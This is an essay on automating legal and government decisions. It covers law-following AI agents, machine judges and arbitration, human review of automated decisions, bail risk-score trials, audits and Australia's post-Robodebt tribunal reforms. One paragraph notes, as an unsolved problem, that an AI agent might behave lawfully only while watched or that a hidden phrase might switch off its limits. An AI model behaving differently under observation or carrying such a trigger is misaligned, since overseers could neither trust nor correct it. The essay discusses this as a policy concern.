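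At present a machine can't legally break the law, because the law imposes duties only on persons. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan therefore propose making AI agents "legal actors", which would have duties but not necessarily any rights. They and their colleagues give a longer version of the proposal in *Law-Following AI* (Fordham Law Review, 2025). Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, compares the idea with Spanish law, which already recognises entities without legal personality. Congress could enforce the duty to follow the law by funding agents only if the government first proved in tests that they complied.

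Anthropic already asks something similar of its AI model, Claude. In the "constitution" it wrote to describe how Claude should behave, the company notes that people who seized power illegitimately have historically needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with an illegitimate power grab, even if Anthropic makes the request.

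This could restore part of the check, but it lets a private company decide what counts as illegitimate. An article in Lawfare raises the question of where such a document gets its authority, since a real constitution limits rulers to protect the people they rule. A government can also avoid a company's rules by downloading a model and running it itself. Rozenshtein notes that Meta could not have stopped DOGE from using its model, because the model was openly available. A law like the one O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want would close this gap, but a president could veto it.

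Even an agent that follows the law has to be told what the law is. If the president's lawyers write an opinion that the audits are legal, the agent may have to accept it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan list the president's power to interpret the law among the problems they have not solved. They also acknowledge that an agent might behave well only while people are watching, or that a hidden phrase might switch off its limits.

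It also matters which laws an agent must obey. Robodebt broke the rules on how to prove a welfare debt, and an agent that obeyed only constitutional and criminal law might have kept sending debt letters. Adding welfare law would help, but a single misreading of it could then make every agent refuse a lawful payment or approve an unlawful debt.

### Courts and their defenders

Courts have no army, so they depend on others to carry out their rulings. Michaels argues that a community with strong reasons to keep up with the law has grown up around American federal judges, and that the judges' power to check the president and Congress may come largely from what this community knows. Lawyers study rulings because a good argument might win the next case. Law professors criticise rulings partly because a judge may listen. If a machine decided the cases, Michaels expects that fewer people would pay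 attention and that the public would hardly respond if the government abused its power.

Pakistan offers some support for the idea that lawyers protect courts. When President Pervez Musharraf suspended the country's chief justice in 2007, thousands of lawyers boycotted the courts and marched in the streets. After two years of protests and a change of government, the judge was back in office for good. Opposition parties and television stations also helped. But a similar march to defend a court's software seems unlikely.

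Lawyers also notice when officials get the law wrong. For example, outside lawyers noticed that Australia's benefit cancellations were unlawful. With fewer lawyers, such errors would be noticed less often.

Still, Michaels's argument applies mainly to replacing the judges whose rulings lawyers care about. Estonia's automatic payment orders cover undisputed claims, so they probably took little interesting work from anyone. Small claims might be similar, since many people already bring them without a lawyer.

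In *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, Winter (2022) doubts that less public attention to court cases would be a loss. The public often gets absorbed in an unusual case that has little effect on anyone else. If machines decided the cases, Winter suggests, people might pay more attention to questions about the rules, such as how many defendants a state should jail to prevent a given amount of crime. That is possible, but people often come to care about a rule through an individual case, as happened with the Connecticut contraception case.

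Winter thinks courts would lose power for a different reason. He considers an AI that could match human judges at everything they do, and sets out a chain of effects:

1. As machines replace judges, people see the courts as having less democratic legitimacy.
2. Legislatures use this as a reason to write more specific laws, which leave the machines less discretion.
3. The public begins to blame the legislature for court rulings it dislikes, so even politicians who value independent courts come under pressure to restrict the machines further.
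4. Power collects in the legislature, and the courts stop being independent of it.

Winter calls the outcome highly uncertain. The first step depends on public opinion, which might become more favourable as people get used to machine judges. A government could also gain influence over the courts more directly. If all the courts use one system, it may need only to control the contract for the next update, whereas influencing a thousand judges means appointing, promoting or threatening many people, some of whom will complain.

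### Companies that sell judges

Whoever builds a court's software makes some of the choices that used to belong to judges. A private company's software can also replace the court entirely, if both sides of a contract agree to use it as their arbitrator. *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025) describes one such product, Arbitrus. Gandall is the chief executive of the company behind it, McLaren is its chief technology officer, and they have applied for a patent, so the paper's predictions are partly a sales pitch.

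The Arbitrus paper says the system cuts the cost of resolving a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. But a footnote estimates that an efficient human arbitrator could handle a case worth less than $75,000 for $10,500, and that the machine would do it for half that. Even the lower price would be too high for a tenant trying to recover an £800 deposit.

In their own test of Arbitrus on 100 invented disputes, Gandall and colleagues found no hallucinations and only two sources that didn't support the point. This proves little about whether the reasons support the ruling, as one of the awards they print shows. A woman challenges an insurer's refusal of her health claim, and Arbitrus rules for the insurer. According to its written reasons, she sent the missing proof of income within three days and heard nothing more, and the refusal "may not be entirely justified". Another footnote explains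 that a separate machine-learning model picks the winner. Mismatches like this are unsurprising if a language model then has to write reasons for a result it didn't choose.

A party who dislikes a ruling by Arbitrus can't appeal. Gandall and colleagues say the remedy is to amend the machine for future cases. Two large companies with many contracts between them could negotiate such a change, but a customer with one complaint can't. Gandall and colleagues acknowledge that arbitration is "largely designed so that you lose" and that with Arbitrus "you just lose faster and more transparently".

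Gandall and colleagues predict an "Arbitration State", in which private machines gradually outcompete public courts. People increasingly speak, work and shop on platforms that companies own, and American law lets those companies require arbitration in their contracts. Someone whose bank closes her account or whose insurer refuses a claim would have to have the dispute decided by the company's machine.

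The first part of this is plausible, since many American companies already send their customers to arbitration. But arbitrators need the state more than the prediction suggests. If the losing side refuses to pay, the winner must ask a public court to enforce the award, and the court can decline. A court can also annul an award, as in the Québec case about invented authorities. A legislature could forbid companies to impose machine arbitrators on consumers. Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, think the most promising response is for the government to do more to structure the market.

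Public agencies that buy software also give up some power. For example, the consultants who advised Michigan's unemployment agency to average people's earnings shaped how it applied the law. Winter notes that the algorithm behind COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, is a trade secret. Neither a judge who relies on the score nor the defendant can check how the company weighed the facts.

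### Law as a notification

People may come to think of the law differently if they encounter it mainly as messages on their phones. Even if a machine decides a tenant's deposit claim exactly as a judge would, there is no hearing for a local reporter to attend, and no young lawyer gains experience by arguing the case. Neighbours also lose the chance to hear about the case and disagree over who was right.

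Blass, in *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence*, explains that studies of machine judges usually compare only rulings and reasons, so they tend to miss other effects of replacing human judges. Computer scientists call two systems behaviourally equivalent if an observer can't tell their outputs apart, so equivalence depends on who is observing. A child who takes a clean glass from the cupboard doesn't care whether it was washed by hand or in a dishwasher, but the parent who did the washing does. Blass argues that society as a whole observes everything a court does, so no replacement can be equivalent for everyone.

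Blass's best evidence that such changes have unexpected effects comes from earlier reforms. A 1984 American law was meant to make judges' sentences more consistent, but Blass says it led most defendants to take plea deals instead of going to trial. He overstates the law's effect, because most federal defendants already pleaded guilty before it, though trials did become even rarer afterwards. The example shows that a rule aimed at judges can change what prosecutors and defendants do, but not that automation would make people argue less about the law.

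The evidence for that is very thin. Cases can be decided on paper without machines. Since 2015 a single magistrate in England and Wales has been able to convict people of minor offences, such as watching television without a licence, on written evidence alone, without a public hearing. And automated letters sometimes lead to public disputes. Robodebt led to court cases, a public inquiry and years of press coverage, while the cameras in Arlington led to a petition and a vote. People seem most likely to argue when a system makes an obvious mistake or affects many people at once. A program that was usually right might prompt much less discussion, including about whether its rules were fair.

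The loss of skilled judges is easier to foresee. Judges often learn on small cases before they hear serious ones. If machines took over the small cases, a country that kept human judges for serious cases would need another way to train them, such as having trainees decide a share of the routine cases. The loss would be gradual, because experienced judges would stay in office for years after the training stopped.

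### The case for needing fewer people

Officials with enough discretion to refuse a president's orders can also use it to deny citizens their rights. In the American South before 1965, white registrars kept black applicants from voting by using their discretion to fail them on literacy tests. A program that marked every answer by one published standard would have taken this power from them, though the state governments would probably have chosen an unfair standard. Many officials also resisted the Supreme Court's ruling against school segregation. Bureaucratic friction slows good orders as well as bad ones. Rozenshtein himself thinks AI could make government faster and less biased, and that governments should use it.

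Winter's strongest example is bail. The New York algorithm that Hasday also discusses was trained on data from 758,027 arrests. In simulations, it could cut the number of people jailed before trial by 18.5% to 41.9% without increasing crime, or instead cut crime while reducing racial disparities. Winter cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's explanation that judges pay too much attention to the current charge, so they are too lenient with high-risk defendants accused of something minor and too strict with low-risk defendants accused of something serious.

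With the algorithm, legislators could also see the tradeoffs they were making, such as between jailing fewer people and reducing crime. Winter thinks this transparency may be more valuable than an explanation of each ruling. A man in jail would probably prefer the explanation, which he needs in order to appeal. But if the choice about how many people to jail were published, people could at least debate it. Today that number results from thousands of separate decisions that nobody has added up.

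Cheaper justice would also give more power to people who now have very little. A worker whose employer owes her £300 can't credibly threaten to sue if suing costs more than £300. If a public machine could hear her claim for £10, the employer might pay before she had to use it. But the same technology could leave her worse off if her contract required her to take disputes to a machine chosen by her employer.

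Software can also leave better records than people do. Gandall and colleagues argue that nobody can secretly program a machine to favour the company, since it would be visible in the code, while a human arbitrator who wants repeat business can favour the company without leaving a trace. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan fear that a machine could discriminate without leaving a record. Both can be right, because a written rule that the company always wins is easy to find, but a bias in a learned system may not appear as a readable instruction.

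Investigators can still look for signs of tampering in a program's results. Michigan's records allowed the state to review its old fraud findings, which would have been much harder if officials had kept their reasons to themselves. To check an audit program for political bias, investigators could run the same tax return twice, changing only the party the taxpayer had donated to. But this test requires access to the program, and a president who had tampered with the program would have good reason to refuse access.

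## Does a right to human review solve the problem?

Many governments have settled on a compromise that lets a machine decide first as long as a person can overrule it. *The right to human decision*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that endorse human review of important automated decisions. The compromise helps only if people ask for a review and the reviewer makes better decisions than the machine.

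The quality of human review can vary a great deal. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that Article 22 of the GDPR gives no guidance on how to judge it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to cut the time for an unemployment benefit ruling from three hours to five minutes. Software would read the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would sign or revise. The department would investigate only when the referee disagreed with the software, so a busy referee would have a reason to sign.

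### Huq's case against the right

Huq (2020) argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* that people should have no general right to one. He starts with a case that seems to support such a right. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, could not get housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. Nobody caught the mistake until one conscientious person looked into the result.

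Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, replies that we should judge a right to review by all the cases it affects. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer then checks them all, corrects 40 of the mistakes, and wrongly reverses 5% of the 900 correct decisions:

*100 − 40 + 45 = 105*

The reviewer has helped 40 people like Taylor, but there are more mistakes than before. When a machine is usually right, even a careful reviewer has many more chances to overturn a correct decision than to fix a wrong one.

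Research on predictions suggests that human review can make decisions worse. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl predicted that simple statistical methods would outperform expert judgement. Huq cites two more recent studies in which probation officers made a risk tool's predictions less accurate by overriding them. He also notes that after the federal sentencing guidelines became advisory, differences between judges' sentences doubled by one estimate, and some studies found larger racial disparities.

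The sentencing example is the weaker evidence because it shows that judges disagreed more, not that their sentences were worse. The probation studies are more persuasive, but they are about predicting what someone will do. Taylor's reviewer had to check whether a record was correct, and a person who can make a phone call may be much better at that than a program that can't.

A government could limit review to people who lost and whose scores were close to the threshold. Huq rejects this version too, because undeserving people would also appeal and some would win. In a bail case, that could lead to a violent crime. He expects appeals to depend on money and education as well as on who was wronged. *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, a shorter version of his argument in Psyche, applies this to the A-level grades that Britain estimated from data when the pandemic stopped exams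 in 2020. If the estimates favoured wealthy schools, as critics alleged, and wealthy families were also more likely to appeal, appeals would raise the low grades at those schools without lowering the inflated ones.

He also objects that review adds little where the law lists the relevant facts in advance, because nothing else a person says can count. But the machine may have one of those facts wrong. Robodebt's victims, for example, disputed how much they had earned in a given fortnight, a fact the law already treated as decisive.

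Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one made by a system that avoids flawed training data and meets industry standards. He accepts that machines are unsuitable where data is lacking or the decision involves moral judgement, which rules out many court trials. His argument therefore applies mainly to routine decisions such as welfare claims, and to predictions for bail and sentencing.

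### The case for the right

A person can want a human reviewer without believing that human reviewers are more accurate than machines on average. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) reject the argument that machines must be an improvement because people decide so badly. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Shany (2023) examines whether a right to human review can be justified in the same ways as other new human rights that international law has recognised.

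Huq answers part of this by questioning whether a human decision is more dignified. An official who quickly judges a claimant's character may humiliate her, and a machine makes no such judgment. Some claimants may agree, but in the American and British surveys described earlier, people on benefits were less willing than others to let an AI decide.

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right to challenge AI decisions in addition to general regulation of the systems. This seems better than choosing between the two. Someone who knows that the agency has recorded their wages incorrectly can supply a fact that calibration would not reveal. Huq worries that correcting individual cases will delay repairs to the whole system, but complaints are also one way an agency learns that the system needs repair, as he partly accepts.

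Even so, an individual right to human review does not help people who never use it. The prospect of an appeal also did not make the public noticeably more willing to let an AI decide on benefits.

### What judges do with a risk score

Bail hearings provide some of the best evidence on how people behave when a machine advises them but they make the final decision, because researchers have given judges risk scores in some cases and withheld them in others.

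The scores predict only moderately well. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen defendant who was later rearrested than to one who was not. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six American pretrial tools that found values between 0.64 and 0.73, so in roughly three in ten such pairs, the tools gave the higher score to the defendant who was not rearrested.

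The first randomised field trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores defendants using their age and eight facts about their criminal history. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived and no one else knew the next number, so whether the judge saw the PSA was essentially random.

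In 1,891 cases, the PSA had no significant effect on how often the court misjudged who would reoffend. Judges followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but it may have influenced them less often than that. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) shows that in 54% of the cases where the judge had not seen the PSA, both favoured release without cash bail. Where they disagreed, the PSA was usually harsher. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that the 2020 analysis covered only one judge, who may not be typical.

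*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial of the same tool, with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. The judges decided from documents, without a hearing. In the table, "released" means that the judge did not require cash bail. The last two rows are calculated from the paper's results for each group.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 18.3% | 23.6% |
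| Released, when the PSA recommended it | 20% | 28% |
| Rearrested within two years | about 16% | about 17% |

The PSA led judges to release about 53 more people in every 1,000, an increase too large to be a fluke in a trial of this size. The difference in rearrests is small enough to be due to chance. Whether this is an improvement depends on values. Imai and colleagues find that the more harmful one considers cash bail itself, the stronger the case for showing judges the tool.

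In Utah, judges were harsher than the tool. They saw its recommendations but still refused release to 72% of the people it would have released. They don't seem to have been rubber-stamping, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also find no sign in the research that judges rely too much on risk scores. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence faded over time.

Frequent overrides are one reason scores have had modest effects. Another is that most tools use old statistical methods and a few facts, such as age and criminal record, that judges can usually see for themselves. At sentencing, judges also care about things a risk score doesn't measure, such as what punishment the crime deserves. And a score predicts what will happen if the court doesn't intervene, not whether intervening would help. As Imai and colleagues explain, two defendants can have the same risk even though bail would stop one from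 reoffending and make no difference to the other.

Some overrides are also good and others bad, so their effects can cancel out. In a study of 62 judges that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, some judges did better than the algorithm they overrode, and they were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult. Those who did worse tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of how a defendant will behave. A defendant with a right to a human decision can't choose which kind of judge makes it.

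These findings may not carry over to mass enforcement. A bail judge would have to make the decision anyway, and she is used to trusting her own judgement. An official with five minutes to check a finished ruling has less reason to disagree with it and less time to look for problems.

### Checking decisions that nobody appealed

Few victims of Robodebt or MiDAS appealed, so better reviewers would not have helped most of them. Other designs don't depend on the victim to start the process.

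In a random audit, an independent team takes a sample of decisions and works out the right answer to each from scratch. Suppose software makes 100,000 benefit decisions and 9% are wrong. A sample of 400 should contain about 36 mistakes, enough to estimate that the error rate is between 6% and 12%. If each check takes three hours, the audit takes 1,200 hours, or about eight months of one person's work. Random audits fix the main weakness of appeals, which is that people who don't appeal can seem satisfied when they aren't.

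An audit of this size will often miss a rare fault. If an error affects one decision in 2,000, the chance that none of the 400 cases contains it is

*(1 − 1/2,000)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 82%*

although 50 people have been wronged. The auditors must also contact claimants, because a file can look correct if its data is wrong. And they need to be independent of the agency, which may profit from its mistakes. Psyche reports that the Michigan agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million under MiDAS because of the fraud penalties.

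Agencies could also learn more from the appeals they already receive. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that up to 81% of Australian benefit cases settled when they reached a second tribunal review, but that the benefits agency did not generally record why. Studying those cases would take little work, since the parties have often already worked out what went wrong. But the people who appealed are not a random sample, so these studies can only supplement an audit.

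### Sending doubtful cases to a person

Software can pass a case to an official before the decision takes effect, for example when a predicted probability is close to the threshold. This protects people who wouldn't have known to appeal. It also lets an agency introduce the software in stages. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) recommends using AI for simple cases first and extending it to complex ones only as the methods improve.

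Bail research offers some support for dividing decisions between judges and algorithms. In one simulation that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, letting an algorithm decide only where judges made systematic mistakes gave better results than judges alone. Letting it decide every case gave ambiguous results that depended on the policy's goal.

A confidence threshold can miss cases where the machine is confident but wrong. Robodebt's calculation of average wages over a year involved no uncertainty. A threshold based on missing evidence might have worked better there. If two records conflicted, or if someone hadn't answered a letter, an official would have to investigate before the agency could claim a debt. This would also respect the rules on who has to prove what. Linna and Linna warn that an AI may bypass those rules if it decides on weak evidence.

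In Michigan, such a rule would have had officials review the cases of people who had simply not replied, who were instead treated as liars. It would also have required far more staff. An agency under pressure to save money could later narrow the definition of a doubtful case, so an outside body should have to approve any change to that definition.

### Correcting everyone after one success

Suppose a woman wins an appeal because the software counted one month of her wages twice. The agency could then search for every decision with the same duplicated entry and correct them all. This would be harder with human officials, who may each have made the mistake differently and left no record of it. Correcting every case also helps people who didn't appeal, perhaps because their losses were too small to justify the effort.

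Correcting similar cases works best when the error was a fault in the code or a misreading of the law. If the tribunal merely believed the woman's account of a conversation, there may be no similar cases. Corrections can also leave people worse off, for example if the fault had reduced some debts. A government could decide to correct past decisions only in the person's favour, which would cost money but spare people a second unexpected bill.

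Group correction also gives the agency a much stronger reason to fight the first claimant or pay her to settle, if losing to her means repaying 10,000 people. A class action or other representative claim is harder to end by settling with one person, because it covers the whole group. It can also force an agency to act on a fault that it would rather ignore, but somebody has to fund it, and the result can take years, as it did in Michigan.

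Psyche argues for mandatory audits or an ombudsman over individual lawsuits, because complaints give a partial and possibly distorted picture of a system. That is a good reason to audit, but a court order can get people repaid, which an unfavorable audit report can't do by itself.

### Australia's new tribunal

After Robodebt, Australia changed the law so that an agency would find it harder to ignore tribunal rulings. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal in October 2024. In his speech earlier that year, while Parliament was still considering the bill, Kyrou set out five changes:

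- The tribunal's president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems in the cases it hears.
- The president can send an important case to a new Guidance and Appeals Panel of two or three members, including the president or a deputy.
- The government re-established the Administrative Review Council, which can investigate systemic problems and whose reports go to Parliament.
- The tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing.
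- The tribunal must publish a decision if the president considers that it involves a significant conclusion of law or has significant implications for policy.

Kyrou thinks these powers would have led the tribunal to act against Robodebt by March 2017, when Carney first ruled against it. A senior member would have told the president, who could have sent the next such case to the panel. The department would have had to attend. The panel's ruling would normally have become a guidance decision. Most tribunal members must consider guidance decisions in similar cases, but are not bound by them as they would be by a court's precedent.

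This addresses several failures in Robodebt. Publishing the rulings would have let other recipients and their lawyers learn about them, and the panel would have made it harder for the department to rely on disagreement between members. But someone still has to notice the pattern and decide that it matters. The tribunal received 42,614 applications in the eleven months to May 2024, and cases took 38 weeks on average, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. Senior members who sit on a panel have less time for that backlog.

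Kyrou acknowledges that an agency can also avoid a panel ruling by offering the claimant a good settlement. He responds that the president could alert ministers and the council at the same time. This safeguard depends on the council being funded. Its predecessor lost its funding in the 2015–16 budget, around the time Robodebt began, although the law that created it remained in force.

Publishing a decision doesn't make an agency comply with it either. In August 2024 the old tribunal published a decision, *FTXB*, that cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services recalculated certain debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that on 23 October the department announced it would review the debts according to its own interpretation of the law. This shows that a department can openly disagree with a ruling and keep following its own interpretation, though the case did not test the new panel.

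A stricter law could require the agency to appeal within a fixed time or apply the ruling to everyone affected, so that it couldn't keep accepting losses in individual cases to avoid a broader defeat. The duty should cover only conclusions about the law or the software, because tribunal members can reasonably differ about evidence, and appealing against every ruling on evidence would waste money. Agencies told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that they rarely started test cases, which are meant to settle an uncertain point of law.

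An appeal-or-comply rule would also burden the person who had just won, since the agency could take her to a higher court to settle a question that mattered mainly to others. The Commonwealth Ombudsman suggests that agencies could pay for the claimant's lawyer in a test case. They should also let her keep the money she won, whatever the higher court decides, so that she does not risk losing it in a case brought for everyone else.
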